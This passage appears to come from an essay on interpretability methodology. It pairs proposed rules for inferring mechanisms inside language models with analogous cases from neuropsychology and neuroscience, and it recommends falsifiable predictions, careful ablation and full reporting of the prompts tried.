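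A failure is probably most useful when it contradicts an established theory, as the memory patient KF's did. An interpretability researcher who has no theory that rules out a failure may still find a way to prevent it, but will find it harder to work out what it reveals about the model.

### Rules for inferring mechanisms

Hu and colleagues propose a starting principle about measurement and five more for moving from observations to mechanisms. The table pairs these principles with earlier cases that illustrate the same problems, although Hu and colleagues do not make these comparisons.

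| Principle | Comparable case |
|---|---|
| Findings depend on how researchers measure | Two standard tests for spatial neglect can give different results |
| The choice to study neurons, features or circuits is itself a hypothesis | Price found no region used only for reading, but finer scans showed small selective patches |
| A system may contain information that it does not use | People may think of a quantity when they read a numeral aloud without needing to |
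| Showing that a component matters does not show what it does | Removing a transistor can stop one video game and not another |
| Knowing what components do does not show how they depend on one another | Competition between two sides of a network can imitate the loss of a component for disengaging attention |
| Researchers should check what stays the same in other conditions and systems | A series of patients showed how unusual EM was |

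Their example of the fifth row comes from mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex prepare for it. The halves might work independently, back each other up, or depend on each other. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. This suggested that either half could keep the plan and restore it in the other. The experiment was informative because the three possibilities would lead to different results.

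Vilas and colleagues recommend the same approach for language models. Researchers should derive predictions that could prove their proposed mechanism wrong, and check whether any plausible rival predicts the same result. They should also ask how likely their method would be to show that the mechanism is absent if it were. They can find out by trying the method on a system whose design they already know, as Chater and Ganis did with their circuit of logic gates. Vilas and colleagues also want researchers to test mechanisms on the varied prompts that real users write, and to check whether the mechanisms persist in other models.

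Other recommendations address specific weaknesses. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the divisor fixed during an ablation so that rescaling cannot hide the effect. Trott's distinctions imply that researchers should state whether they expect a mechanism to keep the same function, timing or position in another model.

The remaining rules are inferences from the history of research on patients, not recommendations in these papers. Researchers should report how many prompts they tried before they found a failure. With 13,720 damaged networks, Plunkett and Bandelow showed how easily a large search can turn up rare patterns. Suppose a model gives a bizarre answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 because of accidents of wording. Someone who tries 20,000 prompts will find about 20 such answers, which may look like a pattern if the other 19,980 prompts aren't reported.

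It would also help to run the same tests on several models and publish each model's results separately, as in a case series. An average could hide the fact that two models fail in opposite ways, as it would with MP and WB. The tests should also include tasks that the models do well but that closely resemble the ones they fail, like those Lindsey and colleagues used to explain the false answer about Karpathy.

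Researchers should keep the exact model, prompts and settings that produced a failure, so that anyone who later thinks of a new explanation can test it on the same undamaged model, as long as its developer still makes that version available. Researchers who study patients don't have this option, because they can't go back and test a patient as they were before an illness.
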